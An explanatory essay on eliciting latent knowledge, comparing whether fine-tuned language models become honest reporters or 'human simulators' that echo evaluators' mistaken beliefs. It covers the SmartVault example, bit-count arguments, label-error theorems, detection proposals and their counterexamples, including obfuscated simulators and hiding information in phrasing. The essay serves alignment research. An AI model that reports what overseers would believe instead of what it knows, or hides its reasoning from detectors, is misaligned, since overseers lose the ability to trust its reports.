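# Whether language models trained on human text favor honest translation or human simulation

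## Two ways a model can answer a question, and what training on human text changes

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it has inferred about the world. A model that forecasts a video or continues a text has to use many facts that it does not necessarily include in its output, which researchers call its latent knowledge. Developers can train a model to answer questions about these facts, but they can check an answer only when they know it themselves. A model can pass every such check either by reporting what it has inferred or by giving whatever answer the people checking would give. The two behaviours produce different answers only where those people are wrong.

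Large language models first learn to predict what people write, which might make it easy for them to imitate the checkers. It might also make plain reporting easy, because a model that has processed so much human writing already has human concepts to report in. Nobody has settled which effect is stronger, and people who disagree about it sometimes have different systems in mind.

### Training in outline

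A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by running examples through it, measuring how far each output falls from the desired one (the loss), and shifting the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. The intermediate numbers the network computes for each input are its activations. Often, many settings of the weights would fit the training examples equally well. Training ends at one of them, and its tendency to favor some kinds of solution over others is its inductive bias.

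In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The result is a base model, which continues documents. If the document is a conversation that breaks off after a speaker's name, a base model writes that speaker's next turn. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses base models this way to stand in for human speakers. Chat assistants come from post-training, in which developers train a base model further using example answers, ratings, or reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). Fine-tuning is the general word for further training on a smaller and more specific set of data.

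### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with an imaginary vault called the SmartVault. The vault protects a diamond with more sensors and actuators than a person could operate, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

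Footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. An action sequence might end with a fake on the pedestal or a camera that shows a false picture, and people who watch the predicted footage would approve of it. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly without representing that something would happen to the camera or the diamond. That information is somewhere in its activations, but the people judging the footage cannot see it.

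An obvious remedy is to ask the model what is happening. Christiano and colleagues think of the predictor as first figuring out what is going on and then turning the result into video. They attach a second output, the reporter, which shares the first step but answers questions in words. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is blatant. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly in situations too complicated for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has an understanding of the situation and "the most natural way to answer questions may be to directly translate" that understanding into human language.

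To see what else training might produce, they picture both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net, a web of variables, some of which depend on others, which lets one infer hidden values from visible ones. They want the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts values the predictor has already computed into values of the human's variables. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and reports which of the person's options matches its location.

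The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, runs the human's own inference on them, and gives the conclusion that a person with that evidence would reach. Put the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" to both reporters in four situations:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
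| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after sticking a crude picture over the lens | A picture that anyone can tell is a picture | No | No |
| A thief takes it after altering the camera in a way that no person could detect | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three situations correctly, so these can go into the training data. Nobody can knowingly add the fourth, because a person who saw it would write "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest that followed the report, also compares an untouched diamond with an undetectable theft. The footage is identical, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different answers.

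This is why Christiano and colleagues do not rely on their first hope. The two reporters show "identical behavior on the training set, so they have identical loss", and it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. The losses are identical only if the labels are perfect. If a person mislabels a single example, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any method that fails for even one conceivable predictor, however unlikely. They do not argue that simulation is the usual outcome. With clean labels, the outcome depends on inductive bias, and pretraining on human text presumably changes that bias a good deal.

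### Two readings of pretraining

On the simulation reading, training on human text makes the bias worse. A network trained entirely to predict what people write develops good machinery for working out what a given person would say in a given situation. It can use the same machinery to predict the evaluator, meaning the person or procedure whose judgments serve as training labels. Christiano's earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes the worry that a model can score well in training by reusing this machinery, whereas it may have to build new machinery to put its own conclusions into natural language. Language models also give some everyday support to the idea. Asked what happens when you break a mirror, an advanced model may answer that you get seven years of bad luck. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the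 problem, treats this answer as a success by the standard the model was trained on, since text about broken mirrors probably does continue that way. The essay also guesses, without a test, that the same model would call the claim a superstition if asked whether it was true.

On the translation reading, the same training makes the direct translator easy to learn. People write in response to their surroundings, so a network that predicts their writing has to keep track of those surroundings too. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues use this point to argue against the idea that a language model simulates a single author at a time. They think a highly capable model also needs a picture of the rest of the world. If they are right, a pretrained model already has internal counterparts of diamonds, cameras and thefts, and it learned them together with the words. The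 reporter then has little more to learn than how to look up the right value and express it. Honest answers are also a familiar kind of text. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano observes that answering questions about French sentences honestly is very close to something in the pretraining data, while bluffing convincingly about them is not. A reply in the comment thread calls the bias from pretraining "fairly likely to be adequate" for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, but expresses much more doubt about other domains. Christiano himself considers the closeness to pretraining a weakness of his proposed experiment, which might succeed for a reason that won't apply to questions no human can answer, since the training text contains no human answers to them.

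On both readings, a pretrained model represents the world and the people in it, and uses both to predict text. A buyer who takes a fake for a diamond and a jeweller who later finds out may each write about it, and predicting the two texts takes both the mistaken belief and the fact. Evidence that a language model represents the truth is therefore consistent with both readings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points to studies in which a model's internal states carry signals of truth even while its text misleads, and infers that the relevant knowledge is often there before the outputs express it reliably. A human simulator would show the same pattern, because the worry is that the reporter's answers leave out some of what the predictor has worked out. The readings differ over how much extra learning it takes to get from the pretrained network to each reporter.

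### One network or two

How much extra learning is needed depends on which model contains the knowledge. In the single-model set-up, a language model answers questions about its own knowledge. In the attached set-up, developers connect a language model to another predictor, such as the SmartVault's video network, and train it to answer questions about that network's activations.

The two set-ups are easy to confuse because a language model is also, in a sense, a predictor with a camera. Hubinger and colleagues describe its "camera" as the whole process by which events in the world lead to web pages, which are then collected and filtered into training text. But this camera records human sentences. In the single-model set-up, the network's predictions and the answers one wants from it are both text, and its internal variables formed as it learned to predict human language. Christiano's example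 of this set-up is a model trained on plenty of English and French but few translations between them. The model already uses the tone of a French sentence to predict the next word and can already express itself in English, but it still has to learn to connect the two.

The attached set-up is less favourable to honest answers. From text, the language model learns the concepts of a diamond and of theft, and roughly what people conclude from camera footage. It does not learn which of the video network's numbers represent the diamond's position, because nobody has written about those numbers. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the SmartVault work, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The human simulator can do without most of that map, because once it has the footage and the actions, it can rely on what it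 learned about people from text. Pretraining therefore provides most of what the simulator requires but only the human end of the map that the translator requires. An argument that translation is easy to learn must also give a reason why the map would be easy to find.

This is also why Christiano suggests testing honesty outside language, for instance on a system that plays StarCraft and has to explain the game to a human without having been pretrained on text about it. Success there would be harder to attribute to familiar text.

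Many systems fall somewhere in between. A network trained on text and video together has had some practice at connecting footage with words. Even a pure language model may not fit the single-model set-up cleanly. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the computation but not much of the rest, and they thought it possible that such models reason partly in quite alien ways. When a model's internal concepts don't line up with human ones, which is called ontology mismatch, even a model that reports on itself needs a map from its activations to its own vocabulary. How often different learners arrive at the same concepts is a separate question, discussed under the heading of natural abstraction.

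### Honest, truthful, and whose beliefs

The direct translator is honest, which is a weaker property than being truthful. An honest answer only has to match what the model itself treats as most probable, even if the model is wrong. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the people, the direct translator will report that the diamond is safe, which is honest but false. The human simulator gives true answers in three of the four situations in the table, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up of questions that people can check.

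Researchers who measure honesty in language models distinguish it from accuracy. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues (2025), scores honesty and accuracy separately. Researchers at Anthropic have drawn test cases from MASK. They get a model's answer in a neutral context, treat it as the model's belief, then apply pressure and look for a contradiction. This test can catch a model that changes its answer, but a consistent human simulator would give the evaluator's mistaken belief both times and pass. ELK therefore requires evidence of a model's knowledge that does not come from its answers. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they suggest where to find such evidence, most clearly when a model correctly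 predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

The word "human" is similarly ambiguous. The human simulator imitates the evaluator, one person or procedure with particular evidence, whereas pretraining text comes from many writers who knew different things. In the SmartVault example, that text might include both the thief's confession and the statement of a guard who noticed nothing. A base model has to be able to continue either, and which writer it imitates depends on the document it is given.

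*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* has an example of each kind of imitation. A model that says breaking a mirror brings "seven years of bad luck" is imitating the people who wrote its training text. Developers can probably remove that superstition by marking the answer wrong and the sceptical answer right. But suppose the evaluator gets one label wrong in a long list, and the model has enough knowledge to answer that question correctly. The rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" then fits all the labels, but "tell the truth" does not. So a base model's repetition of things people commonly write is weak evidence about what fine-tuning will do to it, because fine-tuning penalises the writers' errors that the evaluator notices and rewards the evaluator's own errors.

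## Fine-tuning a text-trained model to answer questions: what each behaviour costs to learn

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, so what matters about each reporter is how much it needs beyond what that network already contains. One way to compare reporters is by description length, the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to specify each one to someone who already has the pretrained network. If training tends to produce solutions with short descriptions, the reporter with the shorter description is the more likely result.

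A human simulator needs a model of the evaluator and a way to give it the evidence the evaluator sees. A direct translator needs the human concept the question is about, such as the diamond being in the vault, and a map from the predictor's internal states to that concept. If the network already has a model of people and many human concepts, the reporter needs only enough information to pick out the right ones. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million, while building the item from scratch could take thousands.

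### Whether the simpler reporter is the honest one

Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity to get the translator. This looks promising at first because the simulator has to include everything a person knows about how the world works, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept is represented in the predictor. The difference in complexity grows if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, because a narrow translator needs only a few concepts, while even a narrow simulator needs the whole human model.

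Their objection is that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human, whereas the translator's complexity grows with that of the predictor. For example, a reporter may have to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the map to "people" is fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still with atoms and then fields. At some point it may become longer than the description of a human, which stays the same length. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of layers. But they think translation may already be quite complex for existing deep-learning models, whose inner workings look complicated.

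Pretraining on text changes the part of this comparison that they held fixed. The network has already paid for most of the human model.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The following table uses invented numbers, in bits, to show how the comparison changes. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Without text pretraining, the single-model and attached set-ups are the same case, because the part that answers questions starts untrained in both.

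| | Evaluator | Evidence | Simulator, total | Concept | Map | Translator, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text pretraining | 50,000 | 500 | 50,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Text pretraining, attached set-up | 40 | 500 | 540 | 20 | 5,000 | 5,020 |
| Text pretraining, single model | 40 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

In the first row, the translator takes 42,500 fewer bits to learn than the simulator, for the reason that made the complexity penalty look promising. In the attached set-up, text pretraining lowers the simulator's total by 49,960 bits but the translator's by only 2,980, so the simulator now takes fewer bits. In the single-model set-up, pretraining leaves hardly anything to learn for either. The translator takes 20 fewer bits, a difference that would be too small to rely on even if the inputs were real.

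The attached row depends almost entirely on the size of the map. If the map took 300 bits instead of 5,000, the translator would take 320 bits, fewer than the simulator's 540. They would be equal with a 520-bit map.

The small terms matter more in the single-model row. Suppose a document contains both a thief's confession and a guard's log, and the evaluator has seen only the log. The simulator needs the 30 bits for evidence to leave out the confession. If the evaluator has read everything the model has read, that term falls to roughly zero and the simulator's total drops to 40 bits, below the translator's 50.

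Treating gradient descent as a search for short descriptions is a simplification. Training starts from the pretrained weights and tends to strengthen the existing features that reduce the loss soonest. A 20-bit pointer might be slow to learn if the feature it points to has little influence on the output, while a longer one might be quick to learn if the network already computes something close to the answer. Christiano and colleagues mention early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as ordinary techniques that might push training towards simpler reporters, but neither measures description length. Comparing description lengths helps identify what makes each behaviour harder to learn, but it can't give the probability that training will produce either one.

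### Computation time

The translator might be faster than the simulator even though it is more complex. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run a person's reasoning over the whole video, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising the reporter for the computation it uses, but they see two weaknesses. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer may involve a great many of them. The training questions may also be easy to reason about, in which case the simulator never has to do anything slow. Training could include very hard problems, such as reading an encrypted message, but both reporters could fail on these, which would give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues still find this penalty more hopeful than the one on complexity, because they can't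 rule out a clever set of training questions on which translation is reliably faster.

Pretraining weakens the argument from speed for a language model that answers questions about its own knowledge. Predicting a person's next sentence often requires working out what that person believes, whereas predicting a video doesn't require working out what a viewer would believe. The language model may therefore have already computed the evaluator's belief, at least when the evaluator resembles someone in the document. In that case the simulator can look up its answer, just as the translator does.

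A penalty on reporters that wait for the predictor's last results has a similar problem. In the SmartVault, the translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has registered the theft. The simulator has to wait and see whether anything later reveals the theft to the human, such as a fake screen that rips after the robber has left. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own proposal, in which a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. Once the robber controls the camera, what the human will believe is settled but what will happen to the diamond is not, so the simulator can answer before the translator. With text, the penalty is less effective even without such tampering. People's beliefs are one of the causes of what they write, so it is useful for a text predictor to compute those beliefs well before the output.

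They also consider a penalty based on how closely a reporter depends on its predictor. A translator is specific to one network. It might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and would produce gibberish if those variables meant something else. A simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and developers could penalise it for that. The counterexample is a simulator that memorises what its own predictor looks like and gives nonsensical answers when attached to a different one. A simulator built from a language model would work with unusually many predictors, since its knowledge of people doesn't depend on the video network. It would be easy to detect with this penalty unless it also learned to recognise its own predictor.

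### Reporters that reason for themselves

On one view, a human simulator is only one case of a reporter that works out the answer from the footage and actions instead of reading it from the predictor. Although the name "human simulator" suggests a network that is trying to please people, such a reporter need not represent the evaluator at all. It has learned, from questions people can answer, to reason about as well as people do, and it fails on harder questions because nothing in its training taught it to do better. On this view, developers are looking for a reporter with the right structure, and the right objective would not be enough.

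With perfect labels, this kind of reporter should be slightly easier to learn than a simulator in the strict sense, which has to do the same reasoning and also attribute it to somebody. In the attached row of the table, the reporter needs 500 bits instead of 540 because it doesn't need the 40-bit pointer to the evaluator.

Text pretraining probably makes it a better reasoner as well. A language model given the SmartVault's footage could use what it has read about lenses, reflections and camera faults, and might notice tampering that the evaluator would miss. That would make it look honest on many hard questions, but it would still miss a theft that leaves no trace in the footage, because it never consults the predictor. The distinction is much less clear in the single-model set-up, where the network that reasons about the document is also the one whose conclusions developers want reported.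 There, reasoning for itself from everything it has read comes close to reporting what it has worked out.

### What label errors add

Everything so far assumed perfect labels. Suppose instead that the evaluator labels 10,000 examples and gets 1% of them wrong, in a way that someone who knew the evaluator well could predict. Perhaps the evaluator always takes a glass replica for the diamond. An honest reporter then disagrees with 100 labels, and a description of the training data based on its answers has to include corrections. At an error rate of p, the corrections take about H(p) bits per label, where

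H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.0808 bits per label, so the translator needs about 808 bits of corrections to match 10,000 labels. The simulator needs none because it reproduces the errors.

How much the 808 bits matter depends on pretraining. In the first row of the table, they raise the translator's total from 8,000 to 8,808, still far below 50,500. Closing that gap would take roughly 526,000 labels at the same error rate. In the single-model row, the translator's lead was only 20 bits, which about 250 labels are enough to remove. Even two predictable mistakes among the 10,000 labels would remove it, because identifying two items in a list of that length takes about 26 bits. Small numbers of label errors can be decisive because, after pretraining, modelling the evaluator takes few additional bits.

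More careful labelling that cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the corrections the translator needs from 808 bits to about 114, which is still more than the single-model lead. Unpredictable slips, such as the evaluator sometimes pressing the wrong key, do not change the comparison, because neither reporter can foresee them and both need the same corrections.

The 808 bits are also an upper limit. A reporter could translate honestly about everything except glass replicas and give wrong answers about those. The exception would take perhaps 60 bits. With a 300-bit map in the attached set-up, this patched translator would take 380 bits, still fewer than the simulator. But real evaluators probably make many kinds of mistake, and the translator would need a separate exception for each, while the simulator reproduces them all with a single model of the evaluator.

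Christiano and colleagues consider getting better labels from a human who operates the vault and deliberately tries to fool the people watching. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, the operator knows which one the plan used, while a viewer may never think to check it. A reporter that simulates the viewer would get some of these labels wrong. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within human understanding would get them right, and would fail only on tampering that relies on facts no human knows. A text-trained model may easily learn to simulate this better reasoner instead of the viewer. Its training text includes writing by experts as well as bystanders, and specifying a careful, well-informed person is probably about as easy as specifying a careless one.

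### Two theorems about imperfect evaluators

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions about label errors without counting bits. They model training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the agent's answer and the reward, and whose arrows show causes and the information available for each decision. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An agent that always gives this guess is an evaluation simulator, which is the human simulator under a name that also covers non-human evaluators.

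Their Theorem 5.1 concerns learnable mistakes. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training, its most probable verdict differs from the most probable true answer, given what the agent observes. For instance, the diamond might be gone with probability 0.95 while the evaluator will say it is there with probability 0.9. Answering "gone" then earns the reward one time in ten, and answering "there" earns it nine times in ten. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it always uses the policy with the highest expected reward, even when conditions shift. Every such agent answers "there". To show that the agent is being dishonest rather than mistaken, they use an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that agents which adapt this well must have learned an accurate causal model of their environment.

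The definition distinguishes two kinds of error that can both produce an overall error rate of 1%. If the evaluator gets every glass replica wrong, the mistake is learnable and the theorem applies. If the evaluator errs at random in 1% of all cases, the truth is still the most probable verdict each time, so honesty remains the best policy. In practice, pretraining on text might make some seemingly random errors learnable, because a model that has read a lot about how people go wrong can predict errors that would look random to a weaker model.

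This theorem still applies to pretrained models. When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, the evaluator's own answers earn the most reward, regardless of the starting network. Pretraining can only affect whether training reaches that maximum. A model could end up honest and score slightly below it, but the theorem doesn't cover such a model because it isn't robustly capable in the required sense. The formal proof is also narrower than the short statement of the theorem suggests, because it covers only agents that are optimal on the training distributions. The patched translator would qualify, since it agrees with the evaluator throughout training, so the proof leaves open how an optimal agent would answer in new situations.

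Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. All the training labels are right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the engineer therefore favour the same answers in training but different answers on the deceptive code. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that as far as the developers know it could produce any of them, it may produce the agent that simulates the engineer.

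The theorem covers only indifferent strategies, so it is narrower than the abstract's claim that no feedback-based strategy depending only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. A strategy can score only behaviour and still have a strong inductive bias, especially when it starts from a pretrained network. If fine-tuning a text-trained model reliably produced translators, or reliably produced simulators, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. The theorem shows that perfect feedback alone can't determine which of the two results, and the direction of the bias has to be found by other means.

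Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This excludes ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts don't match human ones. The translator then doesn't have to learn the map listed in the table, which is otherwise the largest part of what it must learn in the attached set-up. Both theorems therefore assume conditions that make honest reporting easier. The first also requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward, so it doesn't directly cover a system whose answers change what happens next.

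### Trying to detect or remove the model of the evaluator

If simulators contain a model of people, developers could look for it. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its 2022 contest, and one family of them tried to train a reporter that can't be used to predict what a human will believe. Some would train an extra model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if the predictions are accurate. Others would measure how much the reporter must change before it predicts people well, or compare its structure with that of a network known to predict them. One variant, which its author calls mind-blindness, trains a separate human simulator and a detector that predicts the simulator's activations from the reporter's, while training the reporter to make the detector fail.

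All of these need a test of how well a model predicts people that is distinct from how well it answers questions. The Alignment Research Center suggests testing how well the model predicts what people say when they are unsure, or how unsure they think they are.

Its counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated simulator. A program can be scrambled so that it gives the same outputs but its inner workings are very hard to use for anything else. Many think a very strong form of this, indistinguishability obfuscation, is plausible, but much weaker scrambling would defeat the contest proposals. If simulation takes far fewer bits than translation, a scrambled simulator takes fewer too. With the invented numbers for the attached set-up, scrambling could add 1,000 bits to the simulator, bringing it to 1,540, well under the translator's 5,020. The center gave the best of these proposals honourable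 mentions and reserved its prizes for ideas that survived the counterexamples it had listed so far.

Text pretraining is a more basic problem for these proposals than obfuscation. A pretrained network models people before anyone trains a reporter, and it will keep doing so whichever reporter training produces. The extra model could extract human opinions from an honest reporter's activations, and a small change, perhaps only a different prompt, would turn that reporter into a predictor of people. The tests would therefore flag both translators and simulators. Developers could apply the tests only to what fine-tuning adds, but a simulator built on a pretrained network adds little more than a pointer to the network's existing model of people, so there may be almost nothing to detect.

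Removing the network's model of people could also damage the translator. Christiano and colleagues count a model as understanding a question if it can predict human answers to practically any hypothetical question that would clarify the terms. They offer this as a sufficient condition, so a network might understand "diamond" in some other way. But a network that learned the word from human writing learned its meaning and what people say about diamonds from the same sentences. Training that erased what people say might well erase part of the meaning too, and the network would then have to relearn from labels a concept that had taken 20 bits to point to.

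Labels alone may not be enough to teach honest translation. Two communities could label the same examples identically even if one understands "Is there a diamond in the room?" as a question about the room and the other as a question about what the speaker believes. Ordinary writing distinguishes the two meanings, because people often write that they thought something was there and it wasn't. A text-trained model therefore has good evidence of which meaning the evaluator intends, so if it gives a false answer, misunderstanding the question is unlikely to be the reason.

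Several prize-winning proposals tried to make simulation score poorly in training without changing the reporter's model of people. One rewards the reporter when its answers help another AI guess the predictor's activations. A simulator's answers contain only what a person could infer from the footage, so they should be less helpful. But a reporter can hide information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions people have no evidence about, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Text pretraining probably makes this easier, since it teaches many ways to phrase an answer and which answers people would find believable.

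Another proposal compresses the predictor's state until it still supports answers to questions but no longer reveals the footage. The simulator could get around this by working out how probable a human would consider each possible world and using those probabilities as the compressed state. The center is unsure whether any network could do that much computation. It expects the best compression in practice to use something like translation in some places and something like imitation in others.

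*ELK Proposal*, a design written in response to the original report, takes the opposite approach by giving the AI a perfect simulation of the human who labels the data. The predictor must do part of its computation through this simulated human. An encoder converts the predictor's state into the human's beliefs, the human reasons from them, and a decoder converts the result back. The hope is that this reasoning improves predictions only if the encoder describes the situation faithfully, so that training for good predictions also trains a translator. The reporter would then have little to learn beyond how a person looks up an answer among their own beliefs.

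Text pretraining gives a network something like this simulated human, though much rougher, and the design shows what is still missing afterwards. Evan Hubinger gave a counterexample in which the encoder shows footage from extra, imaginary cameras to the simulated human. In training this footage is accurate and helps the human reason. In a new situation a thief could fool the imaginary cameras as well, and the human would believe the diamond was safe even though the predictor had registered the theft. Another problem, which the design's author credits to Leo Gao, is that translating probably gets harder to learn as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while simulating the human does not. The author considers it 90% likely that every simple design has a counterexample.

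## A base model completing human documents

The case for simulation is strongest for a base model. Nobody has labelled its answers, so it has no evaluator to imitate. It has only learned to continue documents that people wrote, and people write many false things. If it only imitates writers, it may have no knowledge of its own for developers to elicit.

### Inferring who is writing

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss over many documents is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue a given passage with each token. Whether a continuation is true has no direct effect on the loss.

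How a passage continues depends on who is writing it, and the model usually has to guess. An ideal prediction therefore has the form

p(text | context) = Σ p(author | context) p(text | author, context),

where the sum runs over possible authors. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* gives the same formula as an integral, in which an "author" is a speaker in a particular state, with particular emotions, beliefs and goals. The training data don't record these states, so the model can only infer them from the text. A real network need not compute the sum term by term. The formula describes the output of an ideal predictor and leaves open how a network produces it.

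Suppose a document contains the question "What are the white trails behind high-flying aircraft?" An expert will nearly always answer that they are ice crystals, which form when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. A layman will often say smoke. A conspiracy theorist will usually say that they are chemicals which somebody is spraying on purpose. The following probabilities are invented:

| Author | Ice | Smoke | Chemicals |
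|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Layman | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 5% | 5% | 90% |

On a general forum, perhaps 15% of the people who answer are experts, 75% are laymen and 10% are conspiracy theorists. The probability of "ice" is then 0.15 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 41.9%. Suppose the answer follows the sentence "As usual, the official explanation leaves out what the pilots have told us." If 1% of the experts, 2% of the laymen and 60% of the conspiracy theorists would write this, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the writer is a conspiracy theorist from 10% to 78.4%. If the answer instead follows a cloud physicist's byline, which 30% of the experts, 0.2% of the laymen and 1% of the conspiracy theorists would supply, the probability that the writer is an expert rises from 15% to 94.7%.

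| Context | Ice | Smoke | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 41.9% | 45.2% | 12.9% |
| Remark about the official explanation | 12.9% | 15.5% | 71.6% |
| Cloud physicist's byline | 92.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

The model has the same information about aircraft in all three cases, and only its estimate of the author changes. A model that always favored the true answer would have a higher training loss. If it always gave 98% to ice and 1% to each of the other answers, its average loss after the remark about the official explanation would be 5.79 bits, compared with 1.14 bits for the mixture.

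A model's accuracy also depends on how developers sample from it. They often use a low "temperature", which makes likely continuations more likely and rare ones rarer. This helps explain why models spell so well despite being trained on an internet full of typos. Each particular typo is rare, so low-temperature sampling almost never produces it. A misconception that many writers share becomes more likely instead. With the question alone, a temperature of one half, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, raises smoke from 45.2% to 51.5%. A model can therefore be more accurate than most of the people who wrote its training text when their errors vary, but less accurate than many of them when a lot of writers make the same error.

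### How well base models imitate people

Real base models resemble the formula in at least one respect. The persona-mixture researchers compared seven open base models, ranging from 7 to 24 billion weights, to the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. They used five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems. A model that has learned the human distribution should assign about the same probability to human turns as to its own. The base models nearly did, but the instruction-tuned versions assigned much higher probability to their own turns.

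The comparison is not quite even, since the base models received plain dialogue to continue while the others were told to play the user. A model could also pass the test without inferring anything about the speaker. If it had learned only how often each word occurs, it would assign equal probability to human text and its own. The result is good evidence that pretraining produces a calibrated imitation of how people talk and that later training disturbs it, but weaker evidence about how well a base model infers what a particular speaker believes.

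Such results fit a view of language models that dates from 2022. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call it the simulators framework and say it treats models as able to role-play a wide range of characters. On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, and the characters are like the things that move according to those laws. Just as the same laws apply to two people with opposite plans, a base model can continue the speeches of a hero and a villain without sharing the aims of either, and it can write a scene in which both die. It doesn't reliably answer questions, and may follow one question with several more because exam papers look like that. Someone who wants correct answers has to supply a document in which a correct answer is likely to come next, such as a list of correctly answered questions followed by a new one.

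In *Language Models as Agent Models*, also from 2022, Jacob Andreas made the related argument that a network trained to predict text can come to represent the writer's goals and beliefs without labels for them, because they help predict what comes next.

An author and a character can believe different things, though. In a comment collected in *All of Seb Farquhar's Comments + Replies*, Farquhar suggests that an untuned language model represents the process that generates its data, and that this process is "grounded in authors". The model would then represent characters as a by-product of representing authors, or as a means of doing so. A novelist who writes a character's speech about chemical trails probably knows what the trails are, and may have another character explain it two pages later. To predict the whole novel well, a model has to distinguish the novelist's beliefs from the speaker's.

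### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, measures how often models repeat popular errors. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and finance. Its designers chose questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

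Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of similar form, so the decline wasn't a general loss of competence. Lin, Hilton and Evans called the errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely in the text the model learned from. These errors follow from the mixture formula, since a model that better predicts what people write about knuckle cracking will mention arthritis more often.

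Two features of the benchmark probably exaggerated the decline. Its designers tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded most of those it reliably got right. They also counted "I have no comment" as truthful, and small models gave more answers with little content.

Larger models were at first generally less truthful on the TruthfulQA test, but that trend did not last. In 2023, Meta tested the base versions of its Llama 2 models and reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, a stricter measure than truthfulness alone. The share rose from 33% for the version with 7 billion weights to 50% for the one with 70 billion. The chat version of the largest model reached 64%. The larger models may have learned more from pages that debunk popular errors, or been better at recognising the kind of document in which careful questions get careful answers. They may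 also have seen some of the test, which had been online since 2021. TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest, and a false answer on it doesn't show that the model has no representation of the truth.

### Writers who tend to be right

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Nitish Joshi, Javier Rando and colleagues suggested how a text predictor might learn to represent truth without being given labels for it. A writer who is right about vaccines is more likely than average to be right about tax law, and reliable writers may also share a style and a habit of citing sources. A model can use these regularities to group such writers into a truthful persona. When a document that seems to be by such a writer raises a new question, the model can give more weight to answers that fit the persona.

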